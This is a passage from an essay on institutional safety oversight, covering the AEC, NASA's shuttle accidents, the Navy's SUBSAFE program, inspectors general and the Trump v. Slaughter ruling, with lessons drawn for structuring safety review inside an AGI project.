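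Slaughter sued and lost in the Supreme Court. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026, the majority held that this removal protection violates the Constitution and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld the same provision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who answers to the voters for how his subordinates use it and must therefore be able to remove them at will. Roberts drew on Madison, who told the First Congress in 1789 that executive officers from the lowest to the highest should depend on the president. On the majority's reading, Madison wanted a strict hierarchy within the executive branch, even though he wanted the branches to be independent of each other. The dissenters found the early history much less settled.

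The ruling's reach is uncertain. Dozens of agencies led by boards or commissions, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have similar protections, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says these now look precarious. The same day, the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. The Court did not settle the position of lower-ranking officers, and the Research Service thinks the *Slaughter* ruling may affect administrative law judges and the civil service. The legal scholar Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion used "extraordinarily broad" language and mentioned no exception for civil-service protections, though other precedents still support them.

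According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules such as those in the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act's ban on investigators helping to decide their own cases therefore stands, even if the people who apply it become easier to fire.

### Which supports an AGI project could have

All of these arrangements drew on support from outside the agency's leadership. A private developer and a state-run project could each find substitutes for some of that support.

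| Support | What it did in government | Private developer | State-run project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Kept the civil rights office in legal existence | Only if a legislature requires the unit; the company can usually amend its own charter | Available if Congress passes one |
| Courts | Heard the nonprofits' case and ordered the notices | Can enforce contracts, but outsiders can rarely sue over an internal safety policy | Available, though secrecy may hide the grounds for a suit |
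| Congress | Received reports; its anger won the office new work | A regulator or independent directors could play this part | Committees whose members and staff may see secrets |
| Tenure | Made it safer for officials to object | Available by contract | Doubtful for senior officials after *Slaughter* |
| Jobs elsewhere | Helped staff keep their own professional standards | Scarce if the company is the sole developer | Scarce, especially for secret work |

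A company may now have more freedom than the government to protect its safety chief from dismissal. *Slaughter* limits Congress's power to restrict a president's removal of officials, but a company can sign a five-year contract with its safety chief and let only an independent board committee dismiss her. The company might still break the contract and pay damages. In a state-run project, the president could probably dismiss a comparable official at will. The Court left the outer bounds of executive power undefined, so Congress might still be able to protect someone who only reviews the government's own training runs, but little in the opinion supports such an exception.

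Congress could still make such a dismissal less useful. The Research Service points out that Congress can require a quorum before a commission acts, and that the Senate can then hold up action by refusing to confirm new members. Suppose a statute required a five-member safety board to approve any large training run, with all five members present. The president could fire a member who refused to approve a run, but the run would have to wait until the Senate confirmed a replacement. A private developer could adopt a similar rule that dismissing the safety chief suspends every run awaiting her signature until the board committee appoints a successor. It would also need to guarantee her unit's staff and budget, or management could keep her and lay off her staff.

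## The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and policed the same technology

The civil rights office at Homeland Security could object to a program but had no power to stop it. On paper, the safety staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had much more power, because no company could build or run a reactor without a license from the agency. But the AEC also wanted companies to build as many reactors as possible.

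Congress created the AEC in 1946 under five commissioners and gave it a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly to make weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), this left the agency with three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Both worked as historians for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the AEC as regulator, and they conclude that the jobs were incompatible within one agency.

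Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, added to the pressure. It worried that Britain and the Soviet Union would get ahead, and it repeatedly threatened to make the AEC build power plants itself if private firms did not. AEC officials did care about safety, since one disaster could have ruined the industry. But according to Walker and Wellock, the officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors.

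### The Fermi reactor

A company needed a construction permit to start building and an operating license to load fuel. The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed each application, as did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. Both advised the commissioners, who made the decision.

In January 1956, a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, later known as the Fermi reactor, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. Fast breeders were a new type of reactor, designed to produce more fuel than they used. The Advisory Committee reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site. In June, while the application was still under review, AEC Chairman Lewis Strauss told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony on August 8.

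Commissioner Thomas Murray then disclosed the Advisory Committee's doubts. When the Joint Committee asked for the report, the AEC offered it only if the members kept it confidential, and it refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. On August 2, the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray against. Their conditional permit required the company to settle the safety questions before operating the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting might delay a very important program.

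The condition let the AEC refuse later, but by then the reactor would already be built. In 1966, three years after the reactor started up, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident supports the Advisory Committee's complaint that engineers knew too little about such reactors, though it doesn't show that the committee had foreseen this particular fault.

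After the 1956 dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered putting promotion and regulation in separate agencies. They advised against it, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. An AGI project could have the same difficulty, since many people able to evaluate a frontier model would rather build one.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, instead proposed to establish the Advisory Committee by statute, make its reports on license applications public and require a public hearing on each reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes, but Anderson attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which provided government insurance against reactor accidents. Congress passed the bill in 1957. From then on, the AEC could not abolish the Advisory Committee, although the commissioners could still overrule it.

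### A separate line to the same commissioners

In 1961, the AEC moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager, who was responsible for weapons and reactor development. The director of regulation now reported directly to the commissioners. Regulators could bring them bad news without going through an executive whose job was to build reactors, but the commissioners were still responsible for both promoting and regulating atomic energy.

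The regulators sometimes said no. They opposed a plant at Bodega Head in California, close to the San Andreas fault, and the utility abandoned it in 1964. At Malibu, the staff accepted the site, but a licensing board found the earthquake design inadequate and the commissioners backed the board. Both projects faced organized local opposition and geologists who challenged the official view. The San Onofre plant, which had only two objectors at its hearing, got its permit easily. It was also farther from known major faults, so the comparison doesn't prove that protest changed the outcomes.

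The 1961 reform left safety research with the AEC's reactor development division, whose head, Milton Shaw, was committed to the rapid growth of nuclear power. The regulators and the Advisory Committee wanted more experiments on the reactors that utilities were already ordering, but the AEC diverted money from that research to breeder reactors. Shaw's division also objected to the regulators' draft rules on earthquakes. The 1969 version dropped the outright ban on building over an active fault, though its other provisions made approval of such a site very unlikely.

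A safety unit in an AGI project could report directly to the board and still be in this position if the research unit decided which experiments to run and how much computing power each one received.

### The accident study that the AEC withheld

In 1957, the AEC published WASH-740, a study in which scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident they considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. In 1964, Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked for an update before Congress decided whether to extend the insurance law. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, led the update, and Brookhaven again did the technical analysis.

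Reactors had grown since 1957, so the worst possible accident would do more damage. One early estimate put the deaths at 45,000, and the scientists soon decided to leave out casualty figures. They projected damage of $17 billion and contamination over an area the size of Pennsylvania. These figures assumed that every safety system failed, and Brookhaven would not estimate how likely that was. A consulting firm tried, but there was so little operating experience that it could not rule out a chance as high as one in 500 per reactor per year, although it believed the true risk was lower.

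Any result would have been awkward for the AEC. If the worst accident was minor, the industry hardly needed government insurance, but if the figure was alarming, opponents of nuclear power would quote it. Beck showed the drafts to an industry committee, whose chairman recommended sending Congress only a brief statement. Commissioner John Palfrey wanted to publish. He pointed out that the AEC seemed to be calling the risk small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the manufacturers to bear.

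Palfrey lost the argument, and in June 1965 the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate, but gave no figures. When an activist asked for the study, Palfrey replied that no new report existed or was being considered.

The letter was accurate but incomplete, and engineers lost little from the omission because the study had found no new kind of hazard. But withholding the numbers was still a failure of the 1961 reform. The regulatory staff had carried out the study and taken it directly to the commissioners, who decided not to release them. Reporting to Congress didn't help either, because Holifield saw a draft of the letter and endorsed it. Reporting bad news to a second body helps only if that body doesn't share the first one's reasons for withholding it.

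### The emergency cooling hearings

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core within about a minute to prevent the fuel from melting. By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that the containment building might not hold a melted core, so public safety depended heavily on the emergency system.

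In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too crude to prove much about a real reactor, but the computer programs the AEC relied on for licensing had not predicted this result.

The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and for a time withheld them even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971, it issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. Critics said every reactor running or awaiting a license could meet them, while Walker and Wellock say some plants would have had to reduce their power. That month, the AEC also stopped funding experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which fuel rods had swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the new limit.

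The AEC's experts had objected internally. On June 1, Morris Rosen, head of a technical branch on the regulatory side, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, told the task force drafting the criteria that existing calculations did not provide a clear basis for licensing.

Outsiders made the dispute public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began challenging the criteria at licensing hearings. To avoid repeating the argument for every plant, the AEC opened a national hearing in January 1972. It lasted 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Ford and Kendall (1974), two of the leading critics, noted that AEC employees made up the hearing board. But the critics' lawyer could cross-examine witnesses, and the AEC released many internal memos under threat of a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

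*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), which reproduces a 1970s account sympathetic to the critics, quotes the record at length. Rosen testified that the AEC was disregarding probably a majority of the knowledgeable people available to its regulators. When the lawyer asked whether any task force member could not personally support the official testimony, Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. The chairman then conceded that Lauben understood the disputed point better than he did. P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, read out the names of 28 people who he said shared his concerns.

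Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, said his laboratory had been forced to remove nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw, whose office reviewed the reports, accepted the word "censoring" but said he was keeping out speculation.

Dissent was risky. Rosen was moved to an advisory post the month the hearing began, Colmar asked for a transfer, and Haire later lost his job as safety manager, though officials denied this was a reprisal. An AEC lawyer accidentally gave the critics a list of hints for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy." But James Schlesinger, AEC chairman since 1971, asked Oak Ridge's director to make sure the lab's scientists testified fully and without reservation.

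The Advisory Committee stayed away from the rule-making hearing. Its chairman, Siess, told Schlesinger in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972) that the public should receive the committee's advice only in written consensus reports. Yet the head of the task force admitted that the three committee members who knew most about emergency cooling had concerns about the criteria. An AGI project's safety committee could avoid this problem by publishing dissenting opinions along with its conclusions.

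The AEC issued its final rule in December 1973, with revisions that Walker and Wellock call small but important, and did not shut down the existing plants. Larger tests that began in 1978 showed that emergency cooling worked better than calculations had predicted, so the critics had probably overestimated the danger. The AEC could not have known this in 1971, and it had cut off some of the research that might have revealed it.

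### The 1974 split

Schlesinger had already tried to change the agency's role. In October 1971, he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political battles, and said the agency should act as a referee. But the AEC had lost much of its credibility by then. The Nixon administration also wanted an agency that would develop many sources of energy, which gave it another reason to break up the AEC.

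The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Weapons and reactor development went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC's commissioners had no duty to promote nuclear power, and a president could dismiss them only for cause. The Act also gave the NRC its own research office, so its staff no longer had to rely on the technology's promoters to fund experiments.

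### The weapons plants

The government's nuclear weapons plants remained outside the NRC's licensing system. The Department of Energy and its predecessors owned them, hired contractors to run them and judged whether they were safe. In September 1988, amid concern about contamination and aging equipment, Congress created the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise the energy secretary. The secretary remained responsible for both running and regulating the plants, and the U.S. Code still describes the secretary as their "operator and regulator."

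The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) requires the Board to give the secretary a draft for comment at least 30 days before it sends a final recommendation. Once the final version is public, the secretary must state in writing whether he accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part. If he rejects it, the Board can repeat or revise its advice. The secretary then makes the final decision, publishes his reasons and reports to Congress. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, the decision goes to the president.

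| Question | NRC, as Congress designed it | Defense Board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the members? | The president, with Senate consent | The president, with Senate consent |
| Who sets the budget? | Congress, which later recovered most of it from industry fees | Congress |
| What may they see? | Licensed plants and their records | Weapons plants, their staff and their information |
| What may they decide? | Whether a plant gets or keeps a license | What to recommend |
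| Whom do they report to? | Congress and the public | The energy secretary, Congress and the public |
| What if leaders disagree? | The company complies or goes to court | The secretary publishes his reasons and may proceed |

The accept-or-reject rule resembles the written-reasons rule suggested earlier for the four-unit AGI project. An energy secretary can still accept good advice and then act slowly, and the rule works only if the Board learns of problems. In 2018, the Department of Energy issued an order that the Board said would restrict its access. The following year, Congress amended the law to guarantee "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the department had assigned to a facility.

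### The NRC's independence since the split

Complaints about safety culture continued after the AEC was split. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where part of a reactor core melted, found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy had survived at the NRC. The commission said the NRC had sometimes favored the industry's convenience over safety. This is not very surprising, since many of the NRC's first employees had come from the AEC.

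President Trump has made the opposite complaint, that the NRC is too cautious and has held back new reactors. In February 2025, he ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules for White House review. In May, he ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order also cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum needed to meet its statutory duties, so the 1957 law still gave it some protection. In June, he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, who said his removal was without cause and contrary to existing law.

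A year later, the Supreme Court did not decide whether its *Slaughter* ruling applied to NRC commissioners. But National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) reads it as covering them, and adds that a president can now enforce White House review by firing an official who refuses to submit to it.

Trump also wants to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. The NRC is still legally separate from the Department of Energy, but if he can dismiss its commissioners at will, the regulators answer to someone committed to building more reactors, as they did after the 1961 reform.

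## NASA and the US Navy's submarine safety program

Congress dealt with the AEC's conflict of interest by moving the regulators to another agency. NASA and the US Navy both kept safety review inside the organization that did the dangerous work, with different results. NASA lost two space shuttles, in 1986 and 2003, and both times investigators found that its safety staff depended on the programs they reviewed. The Navy started a submarine safety program in 1963 and has not lost a submarine certified under it.

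### The Challenger accident

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings failed to seal. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against it because of the cold. Their managers reversed that advice during a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters.

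The Rogers Commission, which investigated the space shuttle Challenger accident, heard many hours of testimony in 1986 before it realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the prelaunch teleconference, and none of them sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

Their reporting lines help explain this. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for getting shuttles ready to fly. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety overall, but only two of his 20 staff worked on shuttle safety and reliability, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth.

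A working safety office might have caught the problem long before that evening. The type of joint that later failed had O-ring damage on one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last. Marshall's reliability director told the commission that the data "just jumps off the page at you" once someone assembles it, but nobody had assembled it. After severe O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, Marshall placed a launch constraint on the next six flights, which meant that it considered the problem serious enough to justify not launching. It didn't tell the shuttle program's managers at Johnson Space Center or headquarters about the constraint.

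In 1983, Johnson's own safety director made this kind of silence easier by proposing a change that ended Marshall's duty to report most flight-safety problems to the program's managers. He later said the old requirements were no longer productive now that the shuttle was "operational". NASA was also shrinking its safety offices at the time, while flying more often.

NASA's safety staff never objected before the Challenger accident, so nobody overruled them. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, heard their experts' warnings and disregarded them.

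### Why the reforms had not held

The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office led by an associate administrator. This official would report directly to the head of NASA, have direct authority over safety throughout the agency and be independent of its programs. NASA created the office in July 1986. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing.

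The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. The head of the new safety office reported to NASA's top management but only set policy and gave advice. He did not command the safety staff at the space centers, who still got most of their money from the programs they were checking. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed this out in 1990 and called for central funding, which NASA never adopted. Each program instead "bought" as much safety work as its budget allowed, and the manager of the whole shuttle program had only one person on his safety staff.

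NASA had also allowed the roles to merge. One official at Johnson held four posts at once across the center, the shuttle program and headquarters. He ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch while also advising the program, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

The program could also waive its own rules. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance issue. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the mission management team looked up NASA's argument for continuing to fly after an earlier strike and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

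Engineers studying the new strike asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused because they didn't expect a danger to the flight, so the engineers had to prove there was one without the pictures that might have shown it. They instead used a computer model designed for debris 400 times smaller than the piece that had hit Columbia. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but said little.

In its first briefings to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA described a culture in which any employee could halt an operation at the slightest sign of a problem. An AI company could easily claim the same. But if everyone has the authority to stop a launch and no one has the job of using it, an engineer who stops one must resist the schedule pressure alone.

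### The Board's remedy

The shuttle program controlled its own schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers. The Board did not think that a stronger reviewer could make up for this, so it recommended taking some of those powers away from the program. NASA should establish an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would at a minimum:

- develop and maintain the technical standards for every shuttle project;
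- be the only body able to grant waivers from them;
- analyze trends and risks at every level, from single subsystems to the whole enterprise;
- own the systems for analyzing failures and reporting hazards;
- analyze hazards across the shuttle as a whole;
- decide what counts as an anomaly;
- independently verify that a shuttle is ready to launch; and
- approve the plan for recertifying the aging shuttles.

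Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost." A separate recommendation would give the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct command of the shuttle program's safety staff.

The most important change under the Board's system is that a manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would have to persuade someone who loses nothing if the launch is delayed. Under the old system, the manager could accept the risk himself, and the safety staff could try to talk him out of it. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick's coverage of the report for FlightGlobal.

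In the four-unit AGI project, requiring safety review's signature had the same effect on the head of research. Giving safety review the power to define anomalies would also help, because a strange test result won't be investigated further if the team that trained the model can dismiss it as noise.

Admiral Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, wanted a permanent process because he expected cost and schedule pressures to return. SpaceNews quotes him telling Congress that he would not want to rely on management to step in once they had, perhaps a year or 18 months later. The Board described the attributes of a safer organization but did not prescribe its structure in detail, according to its executive summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now. The recommendation does not specify whether the head of NASA could launch over the authority's objection.

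### SUBSAFE

The Board took much of its model from the Navy. NASA had also been studying the Navy, and it finished an interim report on the submarine program less than a month before Columbia's launch (NASA, 2002).

The submarine Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States, with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best guess at the cause. A pipe joint probably failed and let water into the engine room, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks so the submarine could surface. During Thresher's last shipyard stay, workers had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 such joints with ultrasound, on the condition that the testing did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of the tested joints were substandard, and if the rest were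 similar, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. Its only purpose is to make sure that a submarine stays watertight and can surface if it floods. Other programs cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

Three offices at the Naval Sea Systems Command share responsibility for submarine safety. A program manager runs the construction and maintenance of a class of submarines and is responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to accept departures from them. A safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, and audits everyone who does the work. U.S. Navy slides from a 2012 workshop show the three offices arranged around a certification authority, under the heading "Separation of Powers". Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who has studied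 the program, uses the same phrase in *Engineering a Safer World*.

Suppose a shipyard has installed a valve made of the wrong alloy, and replacing it would take a month. Because the program manager would be accountable for the delay, he may not accept the valve himself. He takes the problem to the technical authority, whose specialists assess the risk and discuss it with the other two offices. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board understood the rule to require approval from both the owner of the requirement and the office that verifies compliance. According to Sullivan, the technical authority makes the final decision on requirements after coordinating with the others. In both accounts, no office can clear the submarine to sail with the valve on its own, because all three take part in the final certification.

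At that point, the program manager presents a package of documents to a senior official. The other two offices attend and must agree with the package. Any of the three offices can stop the process until the Navy has resolved the issue. The official also hears dissenting opinions before approving sea trials, and a second review follows before the submarine may operate without restrictions.

The package is based on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning records such as weld forms and pressure tests, signed by the person who did the work. Without the record, the Navy has no basis for certifying a weld, however good it is. Auditors then sample the records and equipment of one submarine in a certification audit. In a functional audit, they examine a whole organization, such as a shipyard, a contractor or the Navy's own headquarters, to see whether its procedures can produce certifiable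 work. Functional audits resemble the internal audit that Schuett recommends for AI developers.

Certification also continues for the life of the ship. Anyone who later opens up a certified system has to document and sign for the work, and some parts need inspection at fixed intervals. An AI model can also change after its release, for example when a company gives it new tools, so a single approval would not cover later changes.

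| Question | NASA before Columbia | The Board's remedy | SUBSAFE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns the technical requirements? | The shuttle program | The technical authority | The technical authority |
| Who grants exceptions? | The shuttle program | The technical authority alone | The technical authority, after discussion with the other two offices |
| Who pays the checkers? | Largely the programs they check | Headquarters | The Navy, separately from the program manager |
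| Who can stop the work? | In theory, any employee | The authority verifies readiness, but the last word is unsettled | Any of the three offices, until the issue is resolved |

The Navy also gives people a personal motive, which Madison thought a check needed. Many designers and senior managers go on a submarine's sea trials. In compulsory annual training, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

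### How much the record proves

According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Between 1963 and his testimony in 2003, it lost only the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE certified. He said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* gives a similar rate for the earlier period, one loss every two to three years, and calls SUBSAFE "wildly successful".

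That is probably fair, although the comparison somewhat overstates the program's effect. The earlier period includes two world wars and many primitive boats, and Thresher was the first nuclear submarine the Navy lost. Better designs and training must account for some of the improvement.

The division of powers cannot fully explain the rest of the program's success either, because the Navy did not set up the independent safety and quality office until September 1985, more than 20 years into the program. It did so because of worries that discipline was slipping. Reviews over the following months, which the Challenger accident made more urgent, found that people had grown complacent after years of success and were treating standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy investigated even though no certified submarine had sunk. NASA received similar warnings in 1990 and 1999, but the faults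 were still there in 2003.

The three offices are also less separate than they appear in the slides. In 2003, the safety office and the technical authority's submarine representative were both in the Undersea Warfare Directorate, whose head certified submarines after major overhauls. Sullivan, who was outside the directorate, had final authority over the requirements, so his favorable account partly describes his own work. He gives no example of an office stopping a certification that a senior officer wanted, and without one, it is hard to know how the power to stop a certification works under pressure.

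### The launch of STS-121

Discovery's flight in July 2005 publicly tested NASA's reforms after Columbia. Before the flight, an independent group had judged that NASA met the intent of 12 of the Board's 15 pre-flight recommendations. As BTW Media recounts, the shuttle shed another large piece of foam, and NASA paused flights again to redesign the tank. Engineers removed the foam that had come loose but kept some smaller foam wedges, called ice-frost ramps, that covered brackets on the tank.

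At the readiness review for the next mission, STS-121, in June 2006, Chief Engineer Christopher Scolese and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to endorse the launch because they wanted NASA to fix the ramps first. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue, so the launch risked the vehicle but not the astronauts. He also worried that a long delay would squeeze the remaining flights into the few years before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, and recreate the schedule pressure that had hurt NASA before. Scolese and O'Connor didn't change their position, but they didn't appeal either, because they also thought the crew could shelter on the station. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely.

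The safe landing is very weak evidence of who was right. Even if the flight had carried an alarming one-in-50 risk of losing the shuttle, it would have had a 98 percent chance of success. A safe return can even weaken the check, because the next objection looks overcautious. Managers had come to accept foam strikes in the same way, after shuttles kept returning safely.

The way Griffin overruled them was still an improvement on 1986, when the officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know that Marshall had imposed a launch constraint. Griffin heard the objection from the people best placed to make it, gave his reasons and took responsibility in public. In the dispute, everyone also had to state precisely what was at risk. Neither objector's career suffered. O'Connor stayed in his post for five more years and Scolese became NASA's associate administrator in 2007, so their successors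 could reasonably conclude that it was safe to object.

An objection that a leader can openly override therefore does a good deal to prevent honest mistakes, provided he listens. If the leader means to misuse the organization, the objection's value depends on who learns that he overrode it. Griffin answered to the president and Congress, and reporters were asking about his decision within hours. The head of a secret AGI project, by contrast, might overrule his safety chief in front of five people who all work for him.

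Who bears the risk also matters. Griffin could defend his choice because the astronauts had somewhere to shelter and the likely loss was a spacecraft that belonged to his own agency. The public would have no such shelter from a dangerous AI model and would not be present when the decision was made. For such decisions, SUBSAFE's rule that an objection holds until someone resolves it seems the better one to copy.

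### Where the submarine comparison breaks down

SUBSAFE can insist on strict requirements because the Navy knows what to require. Seawater behaves predictably, and engineers have studied pipes, welds and valves for generations. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which researchers often hold up as models of safety, are stable operations whose staff understand nearly everything technical about them. Shuttle engineers, by contrast, had studied foam loss for two decades and still did not fully understand it. Dulac and colleagues argue that NASA would never launch anything if it waited for complete understanding.

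An AGI project is more like the shuttle program than the submarine program. Nobody can specify a trustworthy model the way the Navy specifies a weld, so a technical authority would often rule on exceptions to standards it did not fully trust. It could do better on narrower questions, such as who can copy a model's weights, whether the logs cover every server, and whether the shutdown procedure works. A project could require signed evidence on each of these and refuse to start a run without it.

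But signed evidence can be false. In 2021, the former head metallurgist at Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud. The foundry cast steel for the hulls of Navy submarines. According to prosecutors, she had falsified the results of strength and toughness tests on more than 240 batches of steel between 1985 and 2017. The records looked complete, and the shipbuilders and the Navy accepted them for three decades. A colleague eventually noticed the altered results. No hull is known to have failed because of the steel, but the Navy had to put a great deal of effort into checking the affected submarines.

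The three offices all relied on numbers from one laboratory, so separating the offices did not help. An auditor who reads a developer's safety test results likewise relies on a single source unless she can pick some of the tests at random and rerun them herself.

### The Starliner inquiry

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two NASA astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. Several thrusters failed as it approached the station. Unlike the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the regulator, the officials who had accepted Starliner for flight worked for the customer, NASA, so they had no employer to protect. They still had an interest in the program's success, because NASA wanted a second company, in addition to SpaceX, that could carry its crews.

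Boeing argued that the astronauts could safely come home in Starliner. NASA disagreed and brought the spacecraft back empty in September 2024. The astronauts returned with SpaceX in March 2025, nine months into a trip planned for little more than a week. The cautious side won, despite the long delay and considerable harm to Boeing.

NASA's inquiry, published in February 2026, nevertheless blamed a combination of hardware failures, inadequate preflight testing, poor leadership and a breakdown in culture, and described arguments over the crew's return that had become unprofessional. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the wish to keep two providers had influenced engineering decisions. He also reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, which NASA had not done at the time, partly out of concern for the program's reputation. For just this reason,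 the Board had wanted in 2003 to remove the program's power to decide what counts as an anomaly.

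## Inspectors general in US government agencies

NASA's safety chief could only object to the 2006 shuttle launch, and the administrator he reported to overruled him. NASA's inspector general can't stop a launch either, but audits and investigates the agency and reports to Congress as well as to the administrator. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created this post and 11 others like it. Congress had earlier found widespread mismanagement and weak internal auditors in the federal health and education department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a Senate committee saw an "inherent conflict of interest" in letting officials control the auditors of their own programs. There are now 70 statutory inspectors general.

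### How the Act builds an auditor into an agency

In the larger agencies, the president nominates the inspector general and the Senate confirms her. The law requires them to choose her for her integrity and ability in fields such as auditing or law, without regard to party. She works under the "general supervision" of the agency's head or deputy, and nobody else in the agency may supervise her. Under the U.S. Code, neither the head nor the deputy may prevent her from starting or completing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena during one.

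An inspector general has direct access to the agency's records, hires their own staff and takes complaints from employees, whose identities they are supposed to protect. Congress funds the inspector general's office through a separate account, which makes it hard for the agency's head to move the money elsewhere. If the president requests less for the office than the inspector general asked for, Congress sees both figures.

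Twice a year, an inspector general writes a report that includes a list of the recommendations the agency has not carried out. The agency head must send the report to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not alter it. The inspector general must also post each audit online within three days of giving the agency head the final version.

For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, an inspector general can use a faster procedure known as the seven-day letter. She sends a report to the agency head, who must forward it to Congress unaltered within seven days. In 2019, for example, the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency sent one because the agency's chief of staff would not cooperate fully with two inquiries.

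Inspectors general are least protected against dismissal, because the president may remove them for any reason. An early version of the Inspector General Act, reproduced by the housing department's inspector general's office (HUD OIG), required the president only to tell Congress why, with no deadline. Ronald Reagan dismissed every inspector general when he took office in 1981, although he later rehired some. In 2008, Congress required written reasons 30 days in advance, but the president could still put an inspector general on leave during those 30 days. Donald Trump did this in 2020, when he told Congress that he had lost confidence in the intelligence community's inspector general.

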